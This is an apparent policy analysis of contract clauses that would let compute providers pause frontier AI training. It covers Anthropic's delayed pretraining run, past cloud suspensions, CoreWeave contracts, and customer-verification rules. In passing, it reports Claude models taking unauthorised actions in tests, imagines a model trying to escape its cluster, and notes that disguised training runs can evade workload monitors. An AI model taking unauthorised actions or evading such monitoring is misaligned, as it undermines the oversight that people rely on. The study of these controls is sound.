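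Under such a contract, a supplier can leave only if the customer has broken a term, not simply because it fears the customer's next model. A pause clause in an Amazon or Google contract would therefore have to make an unreviewed run above the threshold a material breach, with days rather than months to fix it, or give the supplier a separate right to suspend service. The published accounts of the prospectus focus on what Anthropic must pay and do not list the conduct that would let Amazon, Google or Microsoft suspend its service today.

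In the draft, Anthropic does warn those investors that compute from third parties might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". Companies list such risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that any supplier holds a particular right. Anthropic also noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Their motives would be as mixed as SpaceX's if they had to decide whether Anthropic's training should stop.

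Anthropic is reducing its dependence on companies that run the machines for it. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in data centres that others operate for it. This splits the supplier's role between a company that owns the chips and one that provides the building and power. A lessor that can end the lease only on default has little control over how Anthropic uses the equipment. If other large developers do the same, fewer suppliers will be able to enforce a pause clause, and drafters would have to include one in the equipment leases as well.

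The commitments also make a long pause hard to afford. In the September draft, Anthropic put its planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. By 10 November its total commitments had reached about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its customers have committed to far less, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic therefore needs fast-growing revenue to meet its fixed payments, and new models are one of its main ways to get it.

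The cost of a short pause depends largely on how the contract measures payments. SpaceX charges monthly, so Anthropic would still pay for a week in which the chips sat idle. Under a minimum-spending commitment, Anthropic could make up for an idle week by spending more later, provided the contract compares its spending with the minimum over a long enough period. If Google makes that comparison once a year, a six-week pause might cost Anthropic nothing extra, but a year-long pause would leave it paying for capacity it never used.

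### A run that started late

Anthropic has since chosen to delay a large training run. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that mainly proposed laws to slow frontier AI development. In it he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph about the delay. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" and needed time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails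 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

This delayed start is the mildest action a pause clause could require, and it spares the developer from stopping a run halfway. A safety standard triggered the delay, and the number of FLOP apparently played no part. Anthropic set the standard, judges whether it has met it, and decides when to resume. Amodei mentioned no supplier, investor or regulator that had asked for the delay or could insist on it.

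Anthropic set itself substantial work for the interval. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

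Anthropic had also paused some training earlier in the year, after disclosing in late July that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after OpenAI had disclosed a pause of its own. Anthropic's pause covered only some training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes that are supposed to keep a model away from outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave each reassigned team security criteria to meet. A pause clause could make meeting such criteria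 the condition for resuming training, if someone outside the company checked them.

### What six weeks of rent comes to

The SpaceX agreements give a rough way to price the delay. At full delivery:

$3.1 billion × 12 ÷ 365 ≈ $102 million a day

$102 million × 42 days ≈ $4.3 billion

This is an upper bound on the SpaceX rent that the delay could have wasted. The full rate applies only once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic did not expect before December, so November's rent was probably lower. At the $1.25 billion a month agreed in May, the same six weeks would cost about $1.7 billion. Anthropic may also have planned to pretrain the model on other suppliers' chips.

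More importantly, chips that aren't training a new model can answer customers' requests, run experiments or improve existing models. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent about $2.4 billion on the compute that served its customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. At that average ratio, paying customers would need to use only about 15% of the spare capacity to cover its rent. The true share is probably higher, because some of the extra capacity would go to subscribers who pay a flat fee and would just run into their limits less often. Even so, the delay may have wasted little or no rent.

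Anthropic could have afforded even the full $4.3 billion in rent. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures reproduced in the blogger thezvi's detailed review of the prospectus, so the rent would have used about 3% of that. A six-week delay would be much harder for a developer with less money, or with chips suited only to training.

The larger loss is probably time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. In its prospectus, Anthropic had warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* acknowledges that index funds also had to buy the stock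 that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors were unconcerned about the delay.

If a pause clause waived Anthropic's rent for six weeks, SpaceX would lose up to $4.3 billion, nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Adding the lost weeks to the end of the term would cost SpaceX less, but the extension would be worth little because either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so the extra weeks in 2029 may never come. An extension would suit the longer Amazon or Google commitments better. The case for relief is strongest when a pause also bars the developer from using the chips to serve customers, since a developer that can still serve them loses much less.

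### Whether outsiders can check the delay

A delay is hard to verify because it consists of something not happening. On LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might be "safety-washing", or presenting an ordinary business decision as a safety measure. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on their later training stages, in which case there would have been a gap between large runs anyway.

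Tech Trenches objects more broadly that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin in January, so the company is the only source for both dates. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is finished. It had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had "recently" decided to put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to the business, and five weeks later Amodei presented it as an example of responsible conduct.

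That earlier disclosure is also the best evidence that the delay is real. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and Anthropic had little to gain by telling prospective shareholders that its next model would be late. Only Anthropic's internal plans could show whether the model would otherwise have been ready for pretraining in November.

Other commenters on LessWrong defended the company. Jacob Young expected a whistleblower to come forward if Anthropic used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. This is plausible, since many employees must know the training schedule, but the absence of a whistleblower only days after the announcement is weak evidence. RogerDearnaley pointed to Anthropic's other sacrifices, especially moving researchers to safety work. These transfers count somewhat against Archimedes' theory, though they too are known only from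 Anthropic's own account. Pretraining staff would be easy to spare during a natural gap between runs, but the first group moved also came from the teams that handle reinforcement learning and run finished models, which should have been busy if the theory were right.

A supplier could not tell much from how busy its data centre was, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers or run experiments while it delayed pretraining. Anthropic also has several suppliers, so none of them sees all of its compute. A supplier would need to know which jobs were running, and even then it could not tell when Anthropic had originally meant to start pretraining.

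An evaluator inside the company could find out more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies how fast they improve, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It left before the planned start of the run. Anthropic has promised evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that developers have not fully kept this promise, partly to protect their intellectual property. To confirm a delay, an evaluator would need a copy of the training plan dated before the decision to delay, and access to the records of what ran on the chips until the new start date. A contract could require the developer to provide both.

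## Cloud customers who were cut off: Parler, Nayara Energy and an Israeli military unit

A compute provider that enforced a pause clause would have to switch off a paying customer, probably over the customer's objections. Cloud companies have done this before. Amazon Web Services (AWS) took the social network Parler offline in January 2021, and a US court refused to order AWS to restore service. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, and reconnected it after Nayara went to court. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. These disputes were about violent posts, sanctions and surveillance. A leading AI developer can also get a contract that protects it much better than Parler's did. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, a specialist provider, rules out almost everything that AWS did to Parler.

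### What the standard terms allow

Most cloud customers accept the provider's published terms without negotiating. The customer agreement of AWS (2026) allows the company to suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer has materially broken the agreement, has failed to pay, or is creating a security risk or legal liability for AWS or anyone else. AWS can also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. The acceptable-use policy of AWS (2021) bans illegal activity, breaking into computer systems, and encouraging violence or "other serious harm". AWS generally warns customers who host prohibited content, because its service terms give them two business days to remove it.

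Google's contract also lets it suspend customers immediately on notice, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms. Google normally emails the customer first but may skip the warning in a security emergency. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspension shuts down whatever the customer is running and locks users out. A training run would stop at once, and the developer might lose access to any checkpoints saved in the same project. Microsoft's acceptable-use policy and AI code of conduct apply to every customer of Azure, its cloud service. According to Microsoft (2025), they require human oversight and access controls and forbid using the service to harm people.

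CoreWeave's standard terms are at least as strict. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to suspend even reserved capacity as soon as it discovers a violation, and to cancel the order from the end of the month in which the violation occurred. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) lets it decide in its "good faith discretion" whether a customer has broken the rules. The policy allows CoreWeave to investigate suspected misuse but doesn't oblige it to. A pause clause would have to require the provider to investigate, or the provider could ignore an oversized run.

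The AWS agreement does not list the size of a training run as a ground for suspension, and neither AWS's nor CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy mentions it. A worried provider could try to treat a large run as a security risk or a serious harm, but this would be hard to argue for a half-trained model that has hurt nobody. CoreWeave's policy bars customers from mining cryptocurrency "without explicit written permission", and a provider could write the same rule for training runs above a compute threshold.

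The companies differ more over what they may inspect. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to run the service or obey the law, so it could not read a developer's training logs just to check a FLOP total. CoreWeave reserves the right to read any information it reasonably considers necessary to enforce its terms.

### What OpenAI negotiated

OpenAI's contract, the *Master Services Agreement*, gives CoreWeave far less power to suspend service. The companies' chief executives signed it in May 2025, and CoreWeave filed it with the US securities regulator with confidential passages blacked out. It forbids suspension "at any time for any reason" outside a short list of exceptions. CoreWeave may suspend service if a court or law-enforcement order expressly requires it to, or if a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand. The other exceptions are unpaid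 bills, outages that OpenAI has agreed to or requested, and events beyond CoreWeave's control. CoreWeave must notify OpenAI immediately, help with any challenge OpenAI wants to make to a court order, and restore service as soon as possible.

The exceptions do not cover misuse, so CoreWeave cannot suspend OpenAI or end the contract for illegal use of the machines or breaches of the acceptable-use policy. CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers the cost of certain third-party claims against CoreWeave.

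CoreWeave also sees less of what OpenAI does. It is not allowed to look at OpenAI's data unless the law compels it to. It can collect performance statistics such as uptime and capacity utilisation, but nothing that would reveal OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI could argue that the size of an unannounced training run is confidential. The text CoreWeave filed contains no limit on training compute, although the blacked-out passages or the separate order forms could include one.

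CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta falls between the standard terms and OpenAI's.

| Contract | When the provider may suspend | Remedy for misuse | What the provider may examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, standard | Immediately on notice, for material breach, security risk, legal liability or non-payment | Termination if the customer cannot fix the problem, or has not within 30 days of suspension | Content only to run the service or obey the law |
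| CoreWeave, standard | Immediately on discovering a violation | Cancellation from the end of the month | Any information it reasonably needs to enforce its terms |
| CoreWeave and Meta | Emergency maintenance, network security, government demands, non-payment | Termination if Meta leaves a material breach uncured; remaining fees fall due | Usage statistics, and information needed to investigate security risks |
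| CoreWeave and OpenAI | Legal orders, agreed or requested outages, events beyond its control, non-payment | Indemnity only | Limited performance statistics; data only where the law compels it |

A training limit in the acceptable-use policy would therefore do almost nothing to restrain OpenAI. It would be better to put the limit in the order form, in which OpenAI buys particular capacity. Under the agreement, a material violation of the order form is a material breach, which can lead to termination. The order form also overrides the rest of the agreement if the two conflict, so the parties could use it to add a new ground for suspension. They would need that new ground because termination is slow. CoreWeave has to give notice, allow OpenAI time to fix the problem, and then keep serving it through a transition period. The filed version does not disclose how long these periods last.

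The exception for legal orders would not clearly entitle CoreWeave to cut off OpenAI if a government ordered only OpenAI to stop training. A regulator that wanted the provider to act would have to address the order to the provider and would need legal authority over it.

### Parler: two days' notice and an undisputed breach

Parler described itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and claimed 15 million accounts. It had used AWS since 2018 and moderated its users' posts lightly. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services just before midnight the next day. AWS said that Parler could not comply with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Parler went offline on the night of 10 January and sued AWS the next morning. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have put it back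 online while the case continued.

Judge Barbara Rothstein denied Parler a preliminary injunction on 21 January 2021. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) focused mainly on two neighbouring clauses in the contract. Parler relied on one that gave a party 30 days to fix a material breach before the other party could terminate. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend as soon as it determined that Parler was in breach. Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts broke AWS's rules, and it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence". The judge concluded that Parler was unlikely to win its contract claim, whether AWS had suspended the service, as AWS maintained, or terminated it.

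Parler also accused AWS of conspiring to help Twitter, but offered no evidence of an agreement between the two companies, and AWS did not host Twitter's main feed. Parler argued that the cut-off threatened it with "extinction", but weakened that argument by admitting that money could compensate for much of the harm. Rothstein added that the public interest did not favour making AWS host violent posts so soon after the riot. The ruling was preliminary and left Parler free to pursue its claims.

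AWS acted fast enough to have stopped a training run, since the example cluster of 100,000 chips would complete only about 7% of a 10^26 FLOP run in two days. Parler then waited ten days for the judge's decision, and by then it had only a bare-bones website that depended on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). A developer that lost the example cluster for ten days would miss about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, even if it later proved that the provider was wrong.

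A developer that was cut off would probably have more to argue about than Parler did. Parler's users had published the offending posts, so AWS could show them to the judge. A developer could dispute the provider's FLOP count, or accept the count and insist that its model was safe. A precise contract would settle most arguments about the count, but a judge who saw no immediate threat to the public might still be less willing than Parler's judge to leave the customer offline.

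AWS's published terms have since become somewhat more favorable to customers. In January 2021 its acceptable-use policy still covered content that was "otherwise objectionable", but the July 2021 version omits that phrase. Under the 2026 agreement, if a customer's conduct justifies a suspension, AWS can terminate immediately only if the customer cannot fix the problem or has not fixed it within 30 days of being suspended. But AWS can still suspend first, so a customer in Parler's position could go offline just as quickly today.

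### Nayara Energy: service restored without a ruling

Nayara owns about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity, and the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in a new round of sanctions against Russia. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and cloud services. According to S&P Global, Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and had denied it access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

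Nayara, whose contract was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, argued that neither the contract nor Indian law justified the suspension. It asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order under India's arbitration law, which lets parties seek urgent court protection. On 28 July the judge formally called on Microsoft to respond. Two days later the court heard that Microsoft had restored the services. Thyagarajan (2025), in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that Nayara's lawyers still wanted the judge to pursue the main application. The judge declined to keep the case open, but let Nayara withdraw it and return if the problem recurred.

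WorldECR (2025) reported that Nayara later described this as a decision in its favour. Nayara got its services back, but the judge never decided whether Microsoft had broken the contract. Microsoft has not fully explained why it reversed course, saying only that it was in "ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity", according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, though those talks may also have reassured Microsoft that it could lawfully resume.

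Microsoft had to interpret the sanctions itself, when one set of laws favoured suspension and a customer in another country was threatening to sue. A provider that had to interpret a pause clause alone would be in a similar position, and might reconnect the developer as soon as a court became involved, before anyone had examined the model. A written decision from an independent reviewer would give the provider something to show the court. The contract should also specify whose legal orders can justify a suspension. Under OpenAI's agreement, CoreWeave could not suspend service merely because its lawyers believed that a new sanctions law required it. It would need a binding demand from a regulator, or would have to argue that "government actions or restrictions" had made it impossible to continue performing the contract.

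If Microsoft misread the sanctions, Nayara was the first to suffer from the mistake, with up to twelve days of disruption. Under standard terms, a customer in that position can often claim little afterwards. AWS's agreement excludes liability for lost profits and unavailable services, and generally caps other damages at what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months. It also allows AWS to charge fees for the period of suspension.

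### The Israeli unit: a breach that outsiders found

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, had been using Azure since 2022 to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Earlier in 2025, under pressure from employees and the public, Microsoft had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology and found no breach of its terms. The new allegations were more precise, and Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, to investigate again.

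Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. The rest of the ministry's business with Microsoft continued.

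A compute provider has similar records of a training run, including invoices and perhaps emails in which its engineers discuss what the developer wants the chips for. But Microsoft's records alone were not enough to expose the surveillance. Smith credited the Guardian's sources, who had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Investigators who have a specific accusation know which invoices and emails to look for, so a pause clause should give whistleblowers a way to reach the reviewer.

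A provider's own staff may know more than its headquarters does. Microsoft also investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about how the ministry was using its systems, according to Israeli press reports summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The subsidiary's chief left the company. Microsoft has since introduced a channel for employees to report suspected misuse of its technology anonymously. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft also promises stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts. A reporting duty is easiest to add to a compute contract before signing, because the provider can still decline the business.

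Fifty days passed between the Guardian's article and Smith's announcement. Microsoft told the ministry of its decision and gave it a chance to show that its use had been legitimate, which is more process than Parler received. In fifty days, the example cluster would perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeding the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. A pause clause could avoid such a delay by letting the provider suspend a run first and hear the developer's objections within days.

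By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had apparently moved its data. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes and reports that it left the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on AWS. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision would not damage the military's operational capabilities. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from shifting the work to its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

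A partly trained model is much easier to move than the reported archive. If it has a trillion weights, a checkpoint saved at 16 bytes per weight takes up 16 terabytes, one five-hundredth of the archive's size. Finding enough chips elsewhere to continue the run would be harder than copying the checkpoint, unless the developer already rented them from another provider.

### Why a large developer is harder to cut off

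Under the terms OpenAI has with CoreWeave, AWS could not have suspended Parler or ended the agreement over its users' posts, and Parler would have had a strong claim for breach. OpenAI probably got such favourable terms because CoreWeave needs its business. By September 2025 the two companies had signed deals worth up to about $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025), and CoreWeave depends on a few large customers for much of its revenue. Spread evenly over five years, that is about $12 million a day. OpenAI generally owes no fees while CoreWeave suspends its service, unless OpenAI's own breach was the sole cause of the legal order behind the suspension. CoreWeave would therefore lose the income while still paying for the machines.

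A wrongful suspension could cost CoreWeave far more. The agreement caps damages and excludes claims for lost revenue, but neither protection applies to wilful misconduct. If CoreWeave knowingly cut off a training run without the right to do so, OpenAI could try to recover the cost of the delay to its model. A New York court would have to decide whether the suspension was wilful misconduct. Because of this risk, a provider is unlikely to enforce a pause clause unless the contract protects it from damages when it follows the reviewer's decision in good faith.

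Developers have good reason to bargain hard over the grounds for suspension. Parler could put a basic page online through another company within days, but a developer that loses 100,000 linked chips may not find a replacement for months. It would want to settle those grounds before signing, while several providers are still competing for the contract.

But even very large technology companies don't always get terms like OpenAI's. Meta agreed that CoreWeave could limit or suspend its service, "in CoreWeave's sole discretion", to protect the security or integrity of the network. CoreWeave could probably use that right immediately if a model tried to break out of its cluster during training, but it could not use it just because a training run was very large.

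## Know-your-customer rules: what a cloud provider can see and report

A compute provider can hardly enforce a limit on training without knowing who its customer is and roughly how much computing the customer has done. Banks have a similar problem with money laundering, so the law requires them to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which they establish who a client is, monitor the account and report suspicious activity. Researchers have proposed similar checks for companies that rent out AI chips, and American lawmakers and officials have tried to make parts of the idea law. The newest US rule, in force since November 2026, is meant to keep Chinese and other restricted companies from renting advanced chips. It doesn't cover the size of an American developer's training runs, so a contract would have to cover that.

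### Bank-style checks for chip customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is the most detailed proposal. Egan and Heim want the US government to impose the checks on providers with enough chips to train a frontier model, and only for customers whose compute passes a threshold. They suggest starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023, and reviewing the figure regularly. Technology companies that train on their own chips might have to keep similar records, though the government would probably need extra legal authority to require this.

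A customer above the threshold would have to disclose:

- its name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number and governing documents
- its directors, senior managers and board members
- the identity, nationality and home address of key staff and of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it
- a general account of what it wants the compute for, and details of anyone it sublets the capacity to

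The provider would check these answers against government registries, ideally before it gives the customer access to any chips. Egan and Heim think this is realistic because customers negotiate such large orders with a sales team. If a customer instead adds capacity gradually, the provider would count the chip-hours and warn the customer at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

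With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the example cluster of 100,000 chips would set off these warnings after about 14 and 23 days, and cross the threshold less than six days after the second one. That may be enough time to verify a company's owners, but it is very little time to test a model for dangerous abilities. A pause clause would also need to require notice before the run starts.

The provider would also keep monitoring customers after the first check. It would reassess any customer that signed a contract taking it over the threshold, bought more compute than its stated project should need, or changed its pattern of use, for example by appearing to train models after saying it would only run finished ones.

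Cloud providers would report to the authorities any customer that matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Most of the suggested warning signs concern sanctions or ties to countries of concern, but one is a request for much more compute than developers typically use for leading models. That sign could alert the government to an American developer with a clean record before the largest training run to date.

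Egan and Heim would let the government order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that violated the scheme. A developer that answered every question honestly and then trained a dangerous model would not have violated it unless the government had also made safety practices a condition of access, which Egan and Heim raise as a possible addition. Citing the history of banking, they also warn that the rules would need real penalties. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

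### From keeping records to stopping a run

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes know-your-customer checks as part of a broader role for compute providers. Providers would protect models from theft, record who used their machines and how much, verify what customers said about their work, and restrict access for customers who broke the rules.

Verification could begin with a developer declaring how it used its chips. For example, it might say that it trained several small models, which need no report, rather than one large model, which does. The provider would check this against its own records and refer any mismatch to the regulator. The provider could also withhold chips for a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

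If the government denied a developer a licence, the provider would enforce the decision by withholding compute. Heim and colleagues also list milder actions, including slowing the customer's access, reducing the number of chips and stopping only the job that caused concern. They treat verification and enforcement separately because the reason for stopping a run might come from a law enforcement agency rather than from anything the provider noticed. This separation fits a pause clause in which an outside evaluator decides and the provider only carries out the decision.

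In 2024, US law did not give the government the powers for this. Heim and colleagues say the government would need new powers and developers would need a way to appeal. They also warn that when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, both profit from fast progress and so have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licences for providers. A contract has the same weakness when the provider has invested in the developer.

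### What a provider can observe

A provider knows how many chips a customer has reserved, of what type and for how long, because it bills for them. The customer can hardly falsify these records. They give an upper limit on the compute used, which for the example cluster is:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 30 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

At the assumed utilisation of 40%, the true figure is about 1.0 × 10^26. Even this may overstate the size of the final training run, because developers also use rented chips for experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that development as a whole can take two to four times the compute of the training itself, in which case the final run would account for only a quarter to a half of the month's total. A contract that relied on billing records would therefore trigger an alert early, and the developer would have to show that its real total was lower.

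Other measurements can narrow the range. Providers already monitor power consumption and network traffic to keep their clusters working, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that the providers often use such data to understand and optimise customers' workloads (computing tasks, such as training a model). A frontier training run should stand out because it keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, and its machines exchange data with one another in regular patterns but exchange little with the internet. A model serving the public exchanges more data with the internet, because it has to receive questions and send back answers.

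The provider can't normally see the customer's code, training data or settings, so it can't tell what the model is for, what it can do or whether the developer has tested it for dangerous abilities. If one company built a dangerous model and another built a harmless one, using the same chips for the same number of hours, the provider's records might look almost identical. If a developer divides a run among several providers, none of them can easily measure the whole run.

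### Telling training from other work

If a pause clause stops training but lets the developer keep serving its customers, the cloud provider has to tell the two activities apart without reading the developer's data. Researchers call this task workload classification.

Earlier classifiers, programs that sort workloads by type, were about 95% accurate on a related task. Heim and colleagues thought a 5% error rate might still be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Two studies from 2026 have done better at recognising training itself.

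In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they trained it on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%, which matters because providers keep buying new chips.

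In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training is identifiable mainly by a brief dip in power when the program updates the model's weights. An inspector could use such a probe where the developer controls the machines and might falsify the chips' own readings, but would need physical access to the hardware. In both studies, some deliberately disguised runs were harder to detect.

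Both experiments were far smaller than a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. A large run might be easier to recognise, since thousands of chips working in sync leave more evidence, but these experiments were too small to confirm this.

Even a small error rate can make most flags false when training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training workloads but wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads. At those rates, a provider that checked 1,000 jobs, 20 of them training, could expect about 20 correct flags and 30 false ones. The provider should apply the classifier only to customers with enough chips to matter, and treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, not to cut off service.

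The line between training and use is also becoming less clear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that it may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, because developers can get better results by giving a finished model more compute for each answer, and because there are more powerful methods of adapting models after training. Reinforcement learning blurs the line further, because the model has to generate many answers before the developer can reward the good ones, and generating them is much the same computation as serving customers. A contract could avoid some disputes over this line by counting all compute on the reserved chips unless the developer shows that it was used to serve customers.

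### The attempts to make the checks law

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their services for large AI training runs. The reporting duty would have covered models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", as quoted by National Law Review. The Commerce Secretary could also have prohibited or set conditions on service to customers from certain foreign jurisdictions.

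The proposal would not have created a general power to pause training. Heim and colleagues point out that the government could act against foreign customers with a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity, but had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The proposal did not cover American developers.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, had other complaints. It told the department that its definition of the services covered lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and that the rule ignored how much access providers actually have to customer information. The complaint about scope has some merit, because the identity checks would have applied to every foreign customer, however little computing it bought, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme would affect only a few very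 large customers.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The rule's AI reporting duty came from the Biden executive order that President Trump revoked. The identity checks originated in an order Trump signed in 2021, so they did not depend on Biden's order alone.

California's SB 1047 went further in 2024, before the governor vetoed it. Its duties applied to operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal connections. The example cluster would just have qualified. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to:

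- record the customer's identity, business purpose, and means and source of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat the check each time a returning customer used that much compute
- log the internet addresses and times from which the customer gained access
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
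- be able to shut down promptly all the resources that the customer was using to train or run models

Unlike the federal proposal, the bill covered American customers. It also required operators to have the technical means for a pause, but it did not say what finding should make them use it, so an operator could have complied without ever pausing anything. A pause clause could name a reviewer and set the conditions for a shutdown and a restart. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no equivalent duties.

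### The rules in late 2026

The US government has since returned to customer checks as part of its export controls. A rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It generally requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing capacity. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether their customers are among these companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data centre won't provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve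 such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence.

The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed and utilisation assumed for the example cluster, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The rule applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model, but only if they are headquartered in a country it targets or work for a company that is. Anthropic and OpenAI would pass the ownership check regardless of the size of their training runs.

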